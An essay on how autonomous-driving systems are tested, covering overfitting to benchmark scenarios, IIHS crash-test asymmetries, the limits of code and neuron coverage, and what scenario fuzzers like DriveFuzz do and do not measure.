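Correlation between versions protects against scores that rise by luck, but developers raise scores deliberately, by looking at the last result before deciding what to try next. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that participants in machine learning competitions may overfit the test data by using the feedback from repeated submissions in this way. If an engineer changes only what the car does in the ten failed scenarios, the new version is almost identical to the old one, but all the differences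 are in scenarios where the score can rise.

### Crash tests on the side that nobody rated

Manufacturers' response to a crash test introduced in 2012 is evidence that they fit real cars to a known test. In the small overlap test, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, a car hits a barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h) with only the outer 25% of its front, on the driver's side. The test imitates a front corner striking a tree, a pole or another vehicle, and the impact bypasses most of the structure that protects people in other frontal crashes. Thirteen manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those earned a good rating.

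IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes a driver-side crash test repeated on the passenger side of seven small SUVs. All seven had good driver-side ratings, but only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Comparison with the driver side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar structural performance |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
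| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches (25 cm) more intrusion, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches (33 cm) more intrusion, and the door opened |

With the bumper covers off, engineers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on the left and right, but the Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical. IIHS thinks their makers probably strengthened only the driver side, with a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness, which nobody can detect by eye.

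Some of the decline has other causes. IIHS picked vehicles that had done well on an earlier test, so a few would have done worse on any second test by chance. IIHS accepts that normal test variability could explain the differences in the Tucson and the CR-V. Cars are also not quite symmetrical, because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a 13-inch difference.

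An older test provides further evidence that manufacturers had responded to the small overlap test. The RAV4 and the CR-V both did well when IIHS ran its moderate overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's width, on the passenger side. Becky Mueller, the study's lead author, noted that many models also face that test in right-hand-drive countries, where the driver sits on the other side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had no such reason to protect both sides. IIHS had also encouraged them to fix the driver side first if that meant improving more vehicles quickly.

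In 2017, IIHS began rating the passenger side. According to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), ten cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, and none had a poor or marginal structure. These were midsize cars from later model years, so the figures do not show how much any one model improved. But the improvement fits the incentive, and Mueller said that some manufacturers had clearly been paying attention.

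The crash tests show that competent engineers working under a public rating scheme can produce an excellent result on the tested case and a poor one on its near mirror image. They don't show how often this happens in driving software. It could be less common there, because reinforcing a second side adds material and weight to every car, while a software fix for cut-ins from the left may also cover the right without extra work. It could also be more common, because someone can take off a bumper and look at the steel, but the code of a learned policy may not reveal that it depends on the cones behind a warning sign. In both cars and software, the gain on the tested case can be real, as it was for drivers of those SUVs, who did get better protection.

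### Benchmark rankings and targeted tests

Driving benchmarks provide related evidence, although much of it has more than one explanation. Li and colleagues ran their four end-to-end autopilots on four sets of CARLA Leaderboard routes and on the critical tests described earlier. The Leaderboard score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that falls with each collision or traffic violation.

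| Route set | InterFuser | Transfuser | MILE | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town05 Long | 57.6 | 49.1 | 10.0 | 27.1 |
| Longest6 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| NEAT | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 41.5 |
| Langauto | 76.9 | 73.7 | 57.0 | 31.3 |

On the Leaderboard, InterFuser came first every time and had no accident while merging. But in the targeted tests, it merged at 4 m/s in front of a car 7.5 m away. With at least 40 m free ahead, it left that car too little room to brake in 64 of 65 runs. All four autopilots had accidents in the targeted tests, both when merging and at junctions where they had to give way, while on the Leaderboard only MILE had an accident when merging.

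The targeted tests also missed some failures. InterFuser and MILE got through most of the traffic-light cases safely, but closer inspection showed that they crossed on red as well. On Town05 Long, the Leaderboard recorded 1.71 red-light violations per kilometre for MILE. Neither the targeted tests nor the Leaderboard would have been enough alone. The Leaderboard's routes contained few difficult merges, so the disagreement between the two methods does not prove overfitting.

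Some of the collisions that lower a Leaderboard score are not the ego vehicle's fault. Li and colleagues attribute 25 of 104 accidents in ordinary traffic to the background vehicles. In some of the special scenarios, a cyclist or pedestrian moves at constant speed whatever happens and can run into the side of the ego vehicle. The score also only weakly reflects differences in how many collisions the ego vehicle does cause. On Longest6, Transfuser caused 20 accidents in ordinary traffic and InterFuser caused 7, but their scores differ by less than five points.

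In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) ran eight planners under one set of rules, partly because they were unsure whether developers had tuned their models to particular benchmarks. Four of the planners show the pattern: TF++ (TransFuser++) and InterFuser, which use cameras and lidar, and PlanT 2.0 and PDM-Lite, which receive exact positions from the simulator. PDM-Lite also follows hand-written rules.

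| Route set | Route length | PDM-Lite | PlanT 2.0 | TF++ | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town05 Short | 100–500 m | 86.9 | 84.1 | 90.2 | 52.0 |
| Town05 Long | 1–2 km | 50.7 | 56.1 | 55.3 | 17.4 |
| Longest6 | about 1.5 km | 64.0 | 70.6 | 2.5 | 5.9 |

Longer routes lower a planner's score even if it has not overfitted to short ones, because they give it more chances to make a mistake and each mistake lowers the score for the whole route. TF++'s score fell from 90.2 to 55.3 on longer routes, but PDM-Lite, which learned nothing from any route, fell by about as much, so the drop is not by itself evidence of overfitting.

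TF++'s score of 2.5 on Longest6 needs a different explanation, since those routes are no longer than Town05 Long's and PDM-Lite did better on them. TF++ completed only 4.6% of the distance, which looks more like an outright failure than somewhat worse driving on unfamiliar roads. Atasever and colleagues had to adapt the older code of TF++ and InterFuser to a newer simulator version, which may have contributed.

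InterFuser's results raise the same doubt. It scored 55.8 on Longest6 in Li and colleagues' evaluation but 5.9 in this later one, which used a newer version of the Leaderboard. The share of the route it completed fell from 80% to 21%. The two papers don't show how much of the drop came from InterFuser's dependence on details of the old simulator and how much came from problems with the conversion. Either way, a score on a named route set means little without the exact versions of the simulator, the Leaderboard and any other software used in the evaluation.

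### Changing one thing at a time

To separate overfitting from difficulty, a tester needs two equally manageable versions of a scenario, only one of which resembles the training data. Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 such pairs of routes for Fail2Drive. Both routes in a pair run through the same place with the same traffic. One contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other changes the object, its appearance, the layout or the required behaviour. The researchers ran each planner with three random seeds.

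| Planner | Success, standard routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

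The seven learned planners lost 22.8% of their successes on average. PDMLite's 95.3%, in the last row, shows only that a vehicle can drive the changed routes safely, because the researchers extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. PDMLite also receives exact object positions, whereas a camera-based planner might fail simply because a pig is harder to recognise than a pedestrian.

The results for PlanT 2.0 largely answer that objection. It too receives exact positions, yet its score dropped the most, from 100 to 0 on construction sites without cones. TF++ failed every construction site without the main warning sign, though it had managed only about a third of the possible score with the sign.

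The four strongest planners coped well with changes that required no reaction, such as a construction site in the next lane, although PlanT 2.0 sometimes swerved anyway. They also mostly still braked when the object ahead looked different. Their combined score fell much further, by an average of 53.6%, when they needed behaviour they had rarely seen, such as stopping and waiting at a fully blocked road. When a wall stood across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, all four fell from nearly perfect scores to zero, including TF++, whose lidar measures distance and should not be affected by a picture.

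These are research planners in a simulator, and the researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar changes, so the 22.8% drop does not predict how much worse any product would do in traffic. It does show that a good score on known scenarios can depend on features that are unrelated to safe driving.

### Hidden, varied and renewed tests

The most direct remedy is to score the final version on scenarios that its developers have never seen. In the example of the 100 versions, running the winner once on 100 fresh scenarios would bring the expected score back to 90. Some benchmarks do this. For example, nuPlan ranks planners on hidden scenarios, according to Atasever and colleagues. Fail2Drive instead publishes everything and forbids developers to train on it, a rule that depends on their honesty.

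Keeping the scenarios secret requires someone independent of the developer to write, store and run them. The developer gets a score but cannot replay the failures, and once the tester hands over a failed scenario so the developer can fix the system, that scenario is no longer hidden. Even a score without details reveals something about the hidden scenarios if developers can request it often enough.

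Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, limits what repeated scores give away. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, sets out the steps:

1. Start with a published error rate of 100%.
2. Measure each new submission on the hidden data.
3. If its error is lower than the published one by more than a fixed margin, publish the new error.
4. Otherwise, leave the published figure as it was.

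If the Ladder uses a margin of 5 percentage points, the published score can change at most 20 times, however many versions a team submits. A developer who tries small variations usually learns only that none of them cleared the margin. Real but small improvements therefore go unreported. The Ladder also cannot distinguish a lucky result on a small suite from a real improvement. If the published score is 90% and a lucky version gets 97%, the Ladder publishes 97%.

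Developers can also get round the limit by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Ten accounts require ten times as much data as one, and halving the permitted error requires eight times as much. In whole-system testing, each extra data point is a simulation run or an afternoon on a test track.

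Another remedy is to draw new values for each test from within set ranges, so there are no fixed points to tune to, but this makes versions harder to compare. Suppose a software change lowers the true pass rate from 90% to 87%. If the old and new versions each run on their own 100 random scenarios, the new version will score at least as well as the old nearly three times in ten. A fixed list is better for catching such a regression, so it makes sense to keep one for daily development and use fresh draws for any figure outsiders will rely on.

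Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme, has moved partway towards varied tests. Its 2026 scheme rates the crash-avoidance functions of new cars, such as automatic emergency braking, not self-driving systems as a whole. *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* defines a standard range of basic tests and an extended range that varies the speeds and the point of impact. The scheme also has "robustness layers", which add complications meant to encourage reliable performance on real roads. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* explains that the programme applies the full framework to frontal collisions and lane departures.

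For frontal collisions, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists what the laboratories change:

- the speed, for example by having the pedestrian in a standard scenario move at 8 km/h
- the starting position
- roadside infrastructure and clutter
- objects that block the view
- glare

The laboratories use these conditions to verify performance already claimed for the car. The conditions are varied, but anyone can read them in advance, so a manufacturer can still design for them. Even so, designing for many conditions is closer to designing for the road than designing for one. Choosing random values within published ranges would make the tests harder to predict, but they would still leave out whatever nobody had thought to list. For example, varying the speed and glare would not test how the car handles a road without its usual cones.

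Test organisations also update their test scenarios. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2025) came out nine months before the current version, and Euro NCAP says it is expanding its scenarios to reflect real accident patterns, including urban encounters with motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026) reports that independent testers will now check how accurately a car displays the speed limit on public roads rather than on a test track.

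Test programmes are slow to renew their tests, however, and results from before and after a change are hard to compare. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* reports that Euro NCAP reviews its protocols every few years and that a rating normally stays valid for six or seven. IIHS began rating the passenger side five years after the driver side, and the Forester's marginal result still applied to the 2018 model.

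IIHS also accepts passenger-side test data from manufacturers, which it audits occasionally, so that it can rate more cars than it could crash-test itself. A manufacturer could in principle run the test several times and submit its best result, which would be the same kind of selection as choosing the software version that scores best. IIHS does not report that any manufacturer has done this, but occasional audits would catch it only if the results differed greatly between runs.

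## What code coverage and neuron coverage measure

Hidden, varied and renewed tests still depend on somebody's idea of what might happen on the road. A tester can also measure how much of the software the tests have run. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision such as "if the light is red". Programmers use code coverage to find code that no test has run, and some fuzzers use it to choose their next input.

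### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a widely used fuzzer for ordinary software, and its relatives repeat a short loop:

1. Start with a few valid inputs, the seeds.
2. Pick one and mutate it, for example by changing a byte.
3. Run the program on the result and record which lines and branches it executes.
4. If the program crashes, save the input for the engineers.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the seeds. Otherwise discard it.
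6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose a program in the car loads road maps, and its routine for tram crossings has a fault that makes the program write past the end of its memory and crash. The routine handles map sections that begin with the four bytes "TRAM", and none of the seed maps contains one. Random guessing would produce those four bytes about once in 4.3 billion (256⁴) tries.

The fuzzer needs far fewer tries if the program checks the bytes one at a time. If each mutation sets one of the four bytes to a random value, the first byte comes out right after 1,024 tries on average (4 positions × 256 values). The program then runs new code to check the second byte, so the fuzzer keeps this file and mutates it further. Four such steps take about 4,100 runs, each of which may last only milliseconds. If the program compared all four bytes at once, the feedback would not help.

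The method suits the map loader because the loader's behaviour depends largely on which branches it executes, so a new branch often means new behaviour. A crash is also a clear sign of a bug, since no map file should crash the loader. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, accept that coverage feedback works well for sequential programs. They argue that it does not suit a driving system, which consists of many small programs that run in loops and react to the data they send one another.

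### The same code at 30 m and at 8 m

Suppose a planner's only rule is to brake at 6 m/s² when the gap to a slower car ahead is under 40 m, and otherwise hold its speed. If the ego vehicle is 10 m/s faster than the car ahead, it uses up 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.3 m of the gap while braking to match its speed.

| Gap at the start | New code reached | Smallest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Both branches | 31.7 m | Pass |
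| 30 m | None | 21.7 m | Pass |
| 10 m | None | 1.7 m | Pass |
| 8 m | None | 0 m | Crash at about 7 km/h |

The first run alone gives 100% line and branch coverage, because the ego vehicle holds its speed until the gap shrinks to 40 m and then brakes. A coverage-guided fuzzer would discard the runs from 30 m and 10 m because they add no coverage, so it would have no feedback to guide it towards 8 m. If it tried 8 m by chance, a collision check would catch the crash, which full braking at 8 m/s² would have avoided. Scenario fuzzers such as Kim and colleagues' DriveFuzz instead use feedback on how the car drives, including its smallest distance to other road users.

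In a modular system, the planner gets its distance to an obstacle from another module, and that distance can be wrong. Kim and colleagues found such a fault in Autoware. Its perception software measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the ego vehicle, and its planner did not account for the car's size. During a turn, the edge of the bumper hit a stationary vehicle that partly blocked the junction. This happened only when the obstacle stood between 14.6 and 15.26 m from the ego vehicle's starting position, a band 66 cm wide. They did not record coverage separately for each distance, but ordinary lines of code can produce a fault like this by computing a bad path from a wrong distance.

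You can learn even less about a neural network's behaviour from its code. The program that runs the network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image, so differences in behaviour come from the pixel values and the learned weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on fifteen networks, three of which steer a car from camera images. For every network, ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute 100% of the code.

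### What tests of Autoware left unexecuted

Kim and colleagues recorded code coverage while DriveFuzz tested Autoware for six hours. Coverage soon levelled off at about 32%, but the car continued to drive through new parts of the map, behave in new ways, collide with things and break speed limits. The unexecuted code included graphics, the user interface and modules that this configuration did not use, such as alternative controllers. Excluding such code would have raised the percentage, but these failures would still have occurred after coverage levelled off.

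In this single six-hour run, on a version of Autoware that is now several years old, coverage had stopped distinguishing new behaviour from old. Kim and colleagues could not apply AFL directly to Autoware for comparison, so the run does not show how many failures a coverage-guided fuzzer would have found. The comparison would also have been slow. A DriveFuzz run took 150 seconds on average, so the 4,100 runs of the map example would take about a week if run one after another.

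Coverage can be more useful for individual functions, which developers check with unit tests. In *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran all the unit tests that Autoware's developers had written. Only 40 of the 103 packages had any, and the tests executed 803 of the 2,206 functions in those packages. The perception and sensing modules had no runnable tests, which Wang and colleagues say is because these modules depend on neural networks and sensors rather than code logic. These figures are not comparable with the 32%, which came from whole-system runs of an older version.

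Some of the code that the unit tests missed clearly matters for driving. No test ran any code in a file that estimates the vehicle's position from its motion. None triggered the branch that handles late messages from the inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Simulated driving may not trigger that branch either. DriveFuzz, for example, makes the driving system wait for the simulator, so a slow simulation does not make sensor data late.

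When coverage is low, the most useful result is the list of lines that the tests never ran. An engineer can go through it, strike out the code that draws screen graphics, and write a test for the code that handles a late sensor message. The test suite cannot have found faults in how the listed lines behave, though it may also have missed faults in lines it did run.

Higher code coverage does not guarantee better tests. Wang and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, write unit tests for 390 Autoware functions. When they gave GPT-4o more information about how the functions depended on one another, the share of lines its tests executed rose from 11.4% to 23.0%. But many tests checked for the wrong result. With GPT-4o-mini and the basic prompt, 134 of the 167 runtime errors were failed checks, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had misunderstood what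 the functions should do. Newer models would probably do better than these two, which date from 2024, but a line would still count as covered once it had run, even if the test checked nothing about the outcome.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

If ten images execute all the code that runs a network, a tester needs something else to count. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage. A neuron here is one unit of the network, which computes a single number from its inputs and passes it on. The neuron counts as activated if that number is above a threshold, so for a set of test inputs T,

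neuron coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons in the network)

- out(n, x) is the output of neuron n when the network receives input x.
- t is the threshold, which the tester chooses.

In the paper's example, a network has eight neurons and a picture of a red car activates five of them at a threshold of 0, so neuron coverage is 62.5%. If a second picture activated two of the other three, coverage would rise to 87.5%.

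Pei and colleagues claimed that neuron coverage estimates how many of a network's learned rules the tests have exercised. They reasoned that each neuron tends to respond to its own feature, such as an edge or a wheel, so an inactive neuron suggests an untested rule. The ten inputs that executed all the code activated 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons in the three driving networks, at a threshold of 0.75. In a network that reads handwritten digits, an image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of these on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

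These results are good evidence that neuron coverage responds to variety in the inputs. It is less clear from the original experiments whether neuron coverage also helps find faults. DeepXplore, the tool in the paper, searches for images on which several networks disagree, and can also try to activate new neurons. In three comparisons on handwritten digits, adding this second goal raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%.

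Pei and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile because many disagreements can share one cause and the images became more diverse. But they measured diversity by how much the pixel values differed from the original image, which does not show how many separate causes the disagreements had.

Full neuron coverage was also easy to reach. Starting from 12 road images, DeepXplore activated every neuron it counted in each of the three driving networks in 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. The count left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. Even so, reaching 100% in seconds from 12 images cannot mean that the tests have covered most of what a camera will see in traffic.

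The figure also depends heavily on the threshold. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured it for networks of different depths. For each of these two image classifiers, they used the same test images at every threshold:

| Threshold | 21-layer ResNet | 54-layer ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.94% | 99.95% |
| 0.45 | 97.3% | 98.0% |
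| 0.6 | 90.2% | 83.8% |
| 0.75 | 75.4% | 58.9% |
| 0.9 | 43.1% | 20.4% |

Both networks look fully tested at the lowest threshold, but the deeper one looks barely tested at the highest. Finer measures also depend heavily on their settings. One divides each neuron's normal range of outputs into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. By this measure, coverage of the 54-layer network is 99.5% with 10 sections per neuron and 57.7% with 10,000. Anyone who reports such a percentage has to give the setting too, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one setting to another.

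### Whether neuron coverage tracks robustness or faults

In this research, a network is robust if small changes to an image do not change its answer. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, examined 100 image classifiers: 25 trained normally and three retrained versions of each, with images from a different attack method added for each version. For each classifier, they computed eight coverage measures and several estimates of robustness, including the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an image that can change the network's answer.

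The rank correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score was between −0.16 and −0.29, on a scale from −1 to 1. Networks on which the tests reached higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. But this part of the study compares different networks on a fixed set of test images, so differences in network design could explain a weak correlation. The retraining results are more direct evidence of whether raising coverage improves robustness. Gains in neuron coverage from the added images did not correlate significantly with gains in robustness after retraining. Dong and colleagues warn that some of their correlations varied with the data and the type of network.

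Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended an experiment by Yan and colleagues on four sets of images. They used DeepHunter, a fuzzer for neural networks that rotates, blurs or brightens images and keeps those that raise coverage. They then retrained networks either on misclassified images that had raised coverage or on misclassified images that had not. None of the 11 quality measures differed significantly between the two groups, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The test could still have missed a small or inconsistent benefit from using the images that raised coverage.

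The same study compared DeepHunter with two methods that use the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error, instead of coverage. The gradient methods produced a significantly higher rate of wrong answers (p < 0.001). Yang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Harel-Canada and colleagues altered a gradient method to raise neuron coverage as well, and found that it became worse at finding images that the network got wrong.

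The retraining results are more favourable to the fuzzer, DeepHunter. Retraining on images from the gradient methods did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and vice versa. DeepHunter evidently finds failures that the gradient methods do not address, so a tester might reasonably run both. It is unclear whether DeepHunter finds these failures because of its coverage feedback or because of the particular ways it alters images.

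All of these experiments used small images of digits, objects, house numbers or land seen from a satellite. None put a network in control of a car, so they leave open how neuron coverage relates to failures in closed-loop driving. But because coverage predicted so little on these simpler tasks, a developer who wants to cite a high figure for a driving network would first have to show that it predicts something about how the network drives.

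### Where code fuzzing helps

Fuzzing can find faults that road scenarios miss, such as the one in the map loader. A scenario suite runs on maps that the developers know to be valid. If none of those maps has a tram crossing, the car can drive every scenario without executing the faulty routine. The fault might then stay hidden until a map update adds the first tram crossing and crashes the loader in every car that receives the update. A fuzzer run on the loader alone could find the fault in minutes.

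Messages between modules can also be fuzzed. A fuzzer can send the planner a negative number of obstacles, a speed that is not a number, or two messages in the wrong order. A working simulator rarely produces any of these, but a failing sensor or a software update might. The oracle is again simple, because the planner should never crash or stop responding in any traffic. If the planner crashes while the car is travelling at 30 m/s, the car has no new plan unless a backup takes over.

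KLEE is a tool that analyses a program's branches to work out inputs that will reach them. Wang and colleagues report that KLEE and AFL, another standard tool, are hard to use on Autoware, partly because they do not support a library that Autoware needs for parallel computing. Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by fuzzing one component in isolation, but they will then miss faults that occur only when several components run together.

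Feedback from the code can help test driving decisions if the target is narrow enough. According to Kim and colleagues, PlanFuzz places physical objects in a driving scene and monitors the planner's code to find objects that stop the planner from doing its job. Their own measurement on Autoware is therefore evidence against using total coverage to guide tests of the whole system, but it does not rule out more specific signals from inside one module.

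### What full coverage would leave unknown

Tests can execute every line and branch and activate every neuron yet still miss dangerous values of ordinary quantities. In the example above, one successful run completed coverage without testing the 8 m gap.

Tests that reach full coverage can also miss combinations. Twenty independent yes-or-no decisions have 40 branches, and two runs can cover them all, one with every answer yes and one with every answer no. But the answers can be combined in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. Neuron coverage can miss combinations too. Pei and colleagues motivate their measure with a network that might mistake a face with a red nose for a car, because ordinary test images rarely activate the neurons for "nose" and "red" together. Yet an ordinary face and a red car would activate the two neurons separately, and neuron coverage would count both neurons as tested.

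Coverage also cannot reveal that code is missing. Kim and colleagues list 30 faults in Autoware and CARLA's Behavior Agent, and attribute six of them to missing features. Neither system had any code to avoid a vehicle that approached from the side or from behind, although Autoware's lidar detected such vehicles. They trace two more faults to badly chosen settings. One of these settings made Autoware aim too far ahead in sharp right turns, so the car drove over the kerb even though the steering code ran as its programmers had intended.

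Like a scenario suite, coverage does not reflect how often each situation occurs in traffic. The planner with the 40 m rule has 100% coverage whether other drivers cut in 8 m ahead of it once a day or once in ten years, but its crash rate from such cut-ins is more than 3,000 times higher in the first case.

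## What scenario fuzzers find, and why a count of failures is not a failure rate

A scenario fuzzer mutates the traffic, weather and route around the ego vehicle, and uses how the car drove in earlier runs to choose what to try next. These fuzzers have found serious faults in open-source driving systems. The count of failed runs they produce does not measure how dangerous a system is, because it depends heavily on how the search works and includes some failures unrelated to the driving system.

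### DriveFuzz step by step

Kim and colleagues ran DriveFuzz on Autoware and on CARLA's Behavior Agent. (It is the fuzzer that went on finding failures after code coverage had levelled off at 32%.) It works as follows:

1. Start from a seed, which is a map with a starting point and a destination. Kim and colleagues used 40 seeds.
2. Add a vehicle, a pedestrian or a puddle, which is an invisible patch of low friction. The vehicle or pedestrian may obey the traffic rules, carry out a set sequence of manoeuvres, head straight for its destination whatever is in the way, or stand still.
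3. Mutate the new object or the weather several times, and simulate each version.
4. Check every frame for a collision, a traffic violation (speeding, leaving the lane or running a red light), or a stop of more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason. Save any run that fails.
5. If no version failed, score the driving in each one, keep the version with the lowest score and return to step 2. The scene therefore becomes more crowded with every cycle.
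6. After a set number of cycles without a failure, move on to another seed.

The score in step 5 is

score = −(ha + hb + ht + os + us + c/md)

- ha, hb and ht count the frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turning. Braking is hard above 0.6 times gravity, or 5.9 m/s².
- os and us count oversteer and understeer, where the car turns more or less than the steering asks for.
- md is the smallest distance to another road user, and c is a weight that the tester sets.

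Suppose the car brakes hard for three frames in one run and comes no closer than 2 m to anyone. In another run it never brakes hard but passes 0.5 m from a pedestrian. With c = 1 the scores are −3.5 and −2, so the fuzzer builds on the first run. With c = 10 they are −8 and −20, so it builds on the second. The value of c can therefore determine which part of the scenario space the fuzzer explores and which failures it finds.

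DriveFuzz exposed 34 bugs. Of the 33 new ones, 17 were in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and three in the simulator. At the foot of a steep hill, Autoware mistook the flat road ahead for an obstacle and stopped permanently. It also lost track of its position under bridges. Behavior Agent checked for obstacles only in its own lane, so it missed those in the lane it was turning into. Engineers can repair faults like these, and a fixed suite might never have included a hill like the one that stopped Autoware.

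The 34 are root causes, which Kim and colleagues worked out by replaying recordings of failed runs. One cause can lead to many failed runs and can produce different kinds of failure. For example, Behavior Agent tried to drive back to route points it had missed, which made it collide in some scenarios and leave its lane in others.

### Other fuzzers, other failures

AV-Fuzzer, an earlier tool, changes the speeds and manoeuvres of two other vehicles and favours runs in which they come close to the ego vehicle. It counts only collisions between vehicles. After reading its code, Kim and colleagues concluded that it was bound to miss 26 of the 34 bugs. They built a competing tool, but AV-Fuzzer never varies the route or puts puddles on the road, so it can hardly find faults that depend on them. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021)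 introduces AutoFuzz, which uses a grammar to generate scenarios and pursues several objectives at once. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes SimsV as a fuzzer that can look for obstacles that the perception software fails to detect.

Different searches of the same system give different counts. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) compares three methods on Apollo, with 40 iterations each. Random mutation found nothing risky and never brought another object closer than 8.9 m. AV-Fuzzer found one near-collision, at 3.6 m. The paper's own fuzzer found another near-collision and two collisions, one with a traffic cone and one with a car. In *SimADFuzz*, Yang, Zhou and Chen (2024) report that their fuzzer found 32 more violations in InterFuser than AV-Fuzzer did, 27 more than DriveFuzz and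 9 more than a third tool. Comparing counts is a fair way to rank fuzzers, but the counts don't show how often Apollo or InterFuser would fail in traffic.

### Whether the ego vehicle caused the crash

Many fuzzers fix the paths of the scripted vehicles before a run starts, so those vehicles do not react to the ego vehicle. *DynNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows three kinds of crash that result. In the first, a scripted vehicle rear-ends the stationary ego vehicle. In the second, one changes lanes abruptly just ahead, and the ego vehicle brakes but cannot stop in time. In the third, one runs a red light at speed and hits the ego vehicle, which is crossing on green.

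Lu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a tool generated 1,109 violations in 240 hours. The researchers diagnosed the violations by hand and attributed all of them to the scripted vehicles. A tool can therefore report many violations without producing evidence of a fault in the driving system.

Kim and colleagues tried to limit this problem in DriveFuzz. Road users start at a distance from one another. Vehicles travel at no more than about 20 mph (32 km/h), and pedestrians at no more than 6 mph (10 km/h). No road user can stand still until the ego vehicle arrives and then jump out. But the road users that head straight for their destinations still drive or walk into things, and some of the reported bugs depend on this. Four of the 30 bugs in the two driving systems are failures to avoid a reckless vehicle that approaches from the side or from behind.

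Kim and colleagues count these missing features against the driving systems, while Lu and colleagues would attribute a typical rear-end collision to the driver behind. Both positions are reasonable, because responsibility depends on what the ego vehicle could have done. A car waiting at a red light with traffic in front of it can't move out of the way, but one with 100 m of free road ahead could accelerate to avoid being hit, and an engineer may well want it to.

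A tester can sometimes calculate whether a crash was avoidable. Suppose the ego vehicle needs half a second to react, can brake at 8 m/s² and closes at 15 m/s on a car that cuts in. By the earlier cut-in formula, it needs 7.5 + 14.1 = 21.6 m to avoid a crash by braking. If the gap is 25 m, a crash points to a fault. If the gap is 15 m, braking alone could not have prevented the crash, and the tester has to check whether the vehicle had room to swerve. Li and colleagues complain that methods aimed only at extreme situations often skip this analysis of the vehicle's acceleration and braking limits.

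Removing unavoidable crashes makes a bug list more useful. But a failure rate that counts every collision as a failure should include them, because real drivers cause such crashes too. Crashes caused by scripted vehicles distort the rate because reckless drivers are far more common in the fuzzer's traffic than on the road.

### Simulator faults, chance failures and wrong labels

Some failures come from the simulator. In one DriveFuzz run, Autoware was turning left and steered harder and harder as it drifted off its path, but CARLA did not apply the commands properly and the car hit a building. In another case, CARLA's map listed a dead end as a valid lane, and the car got stuck behind the gas tanks that blocked it. A third CARLA bug occasionally produced inconsistent results. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) describes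 invisible objects on CARLA's roads that other vehicles can collide with. Naziri and colleagues started vehicles slightly above the road so that these collisions would not inflate their count.

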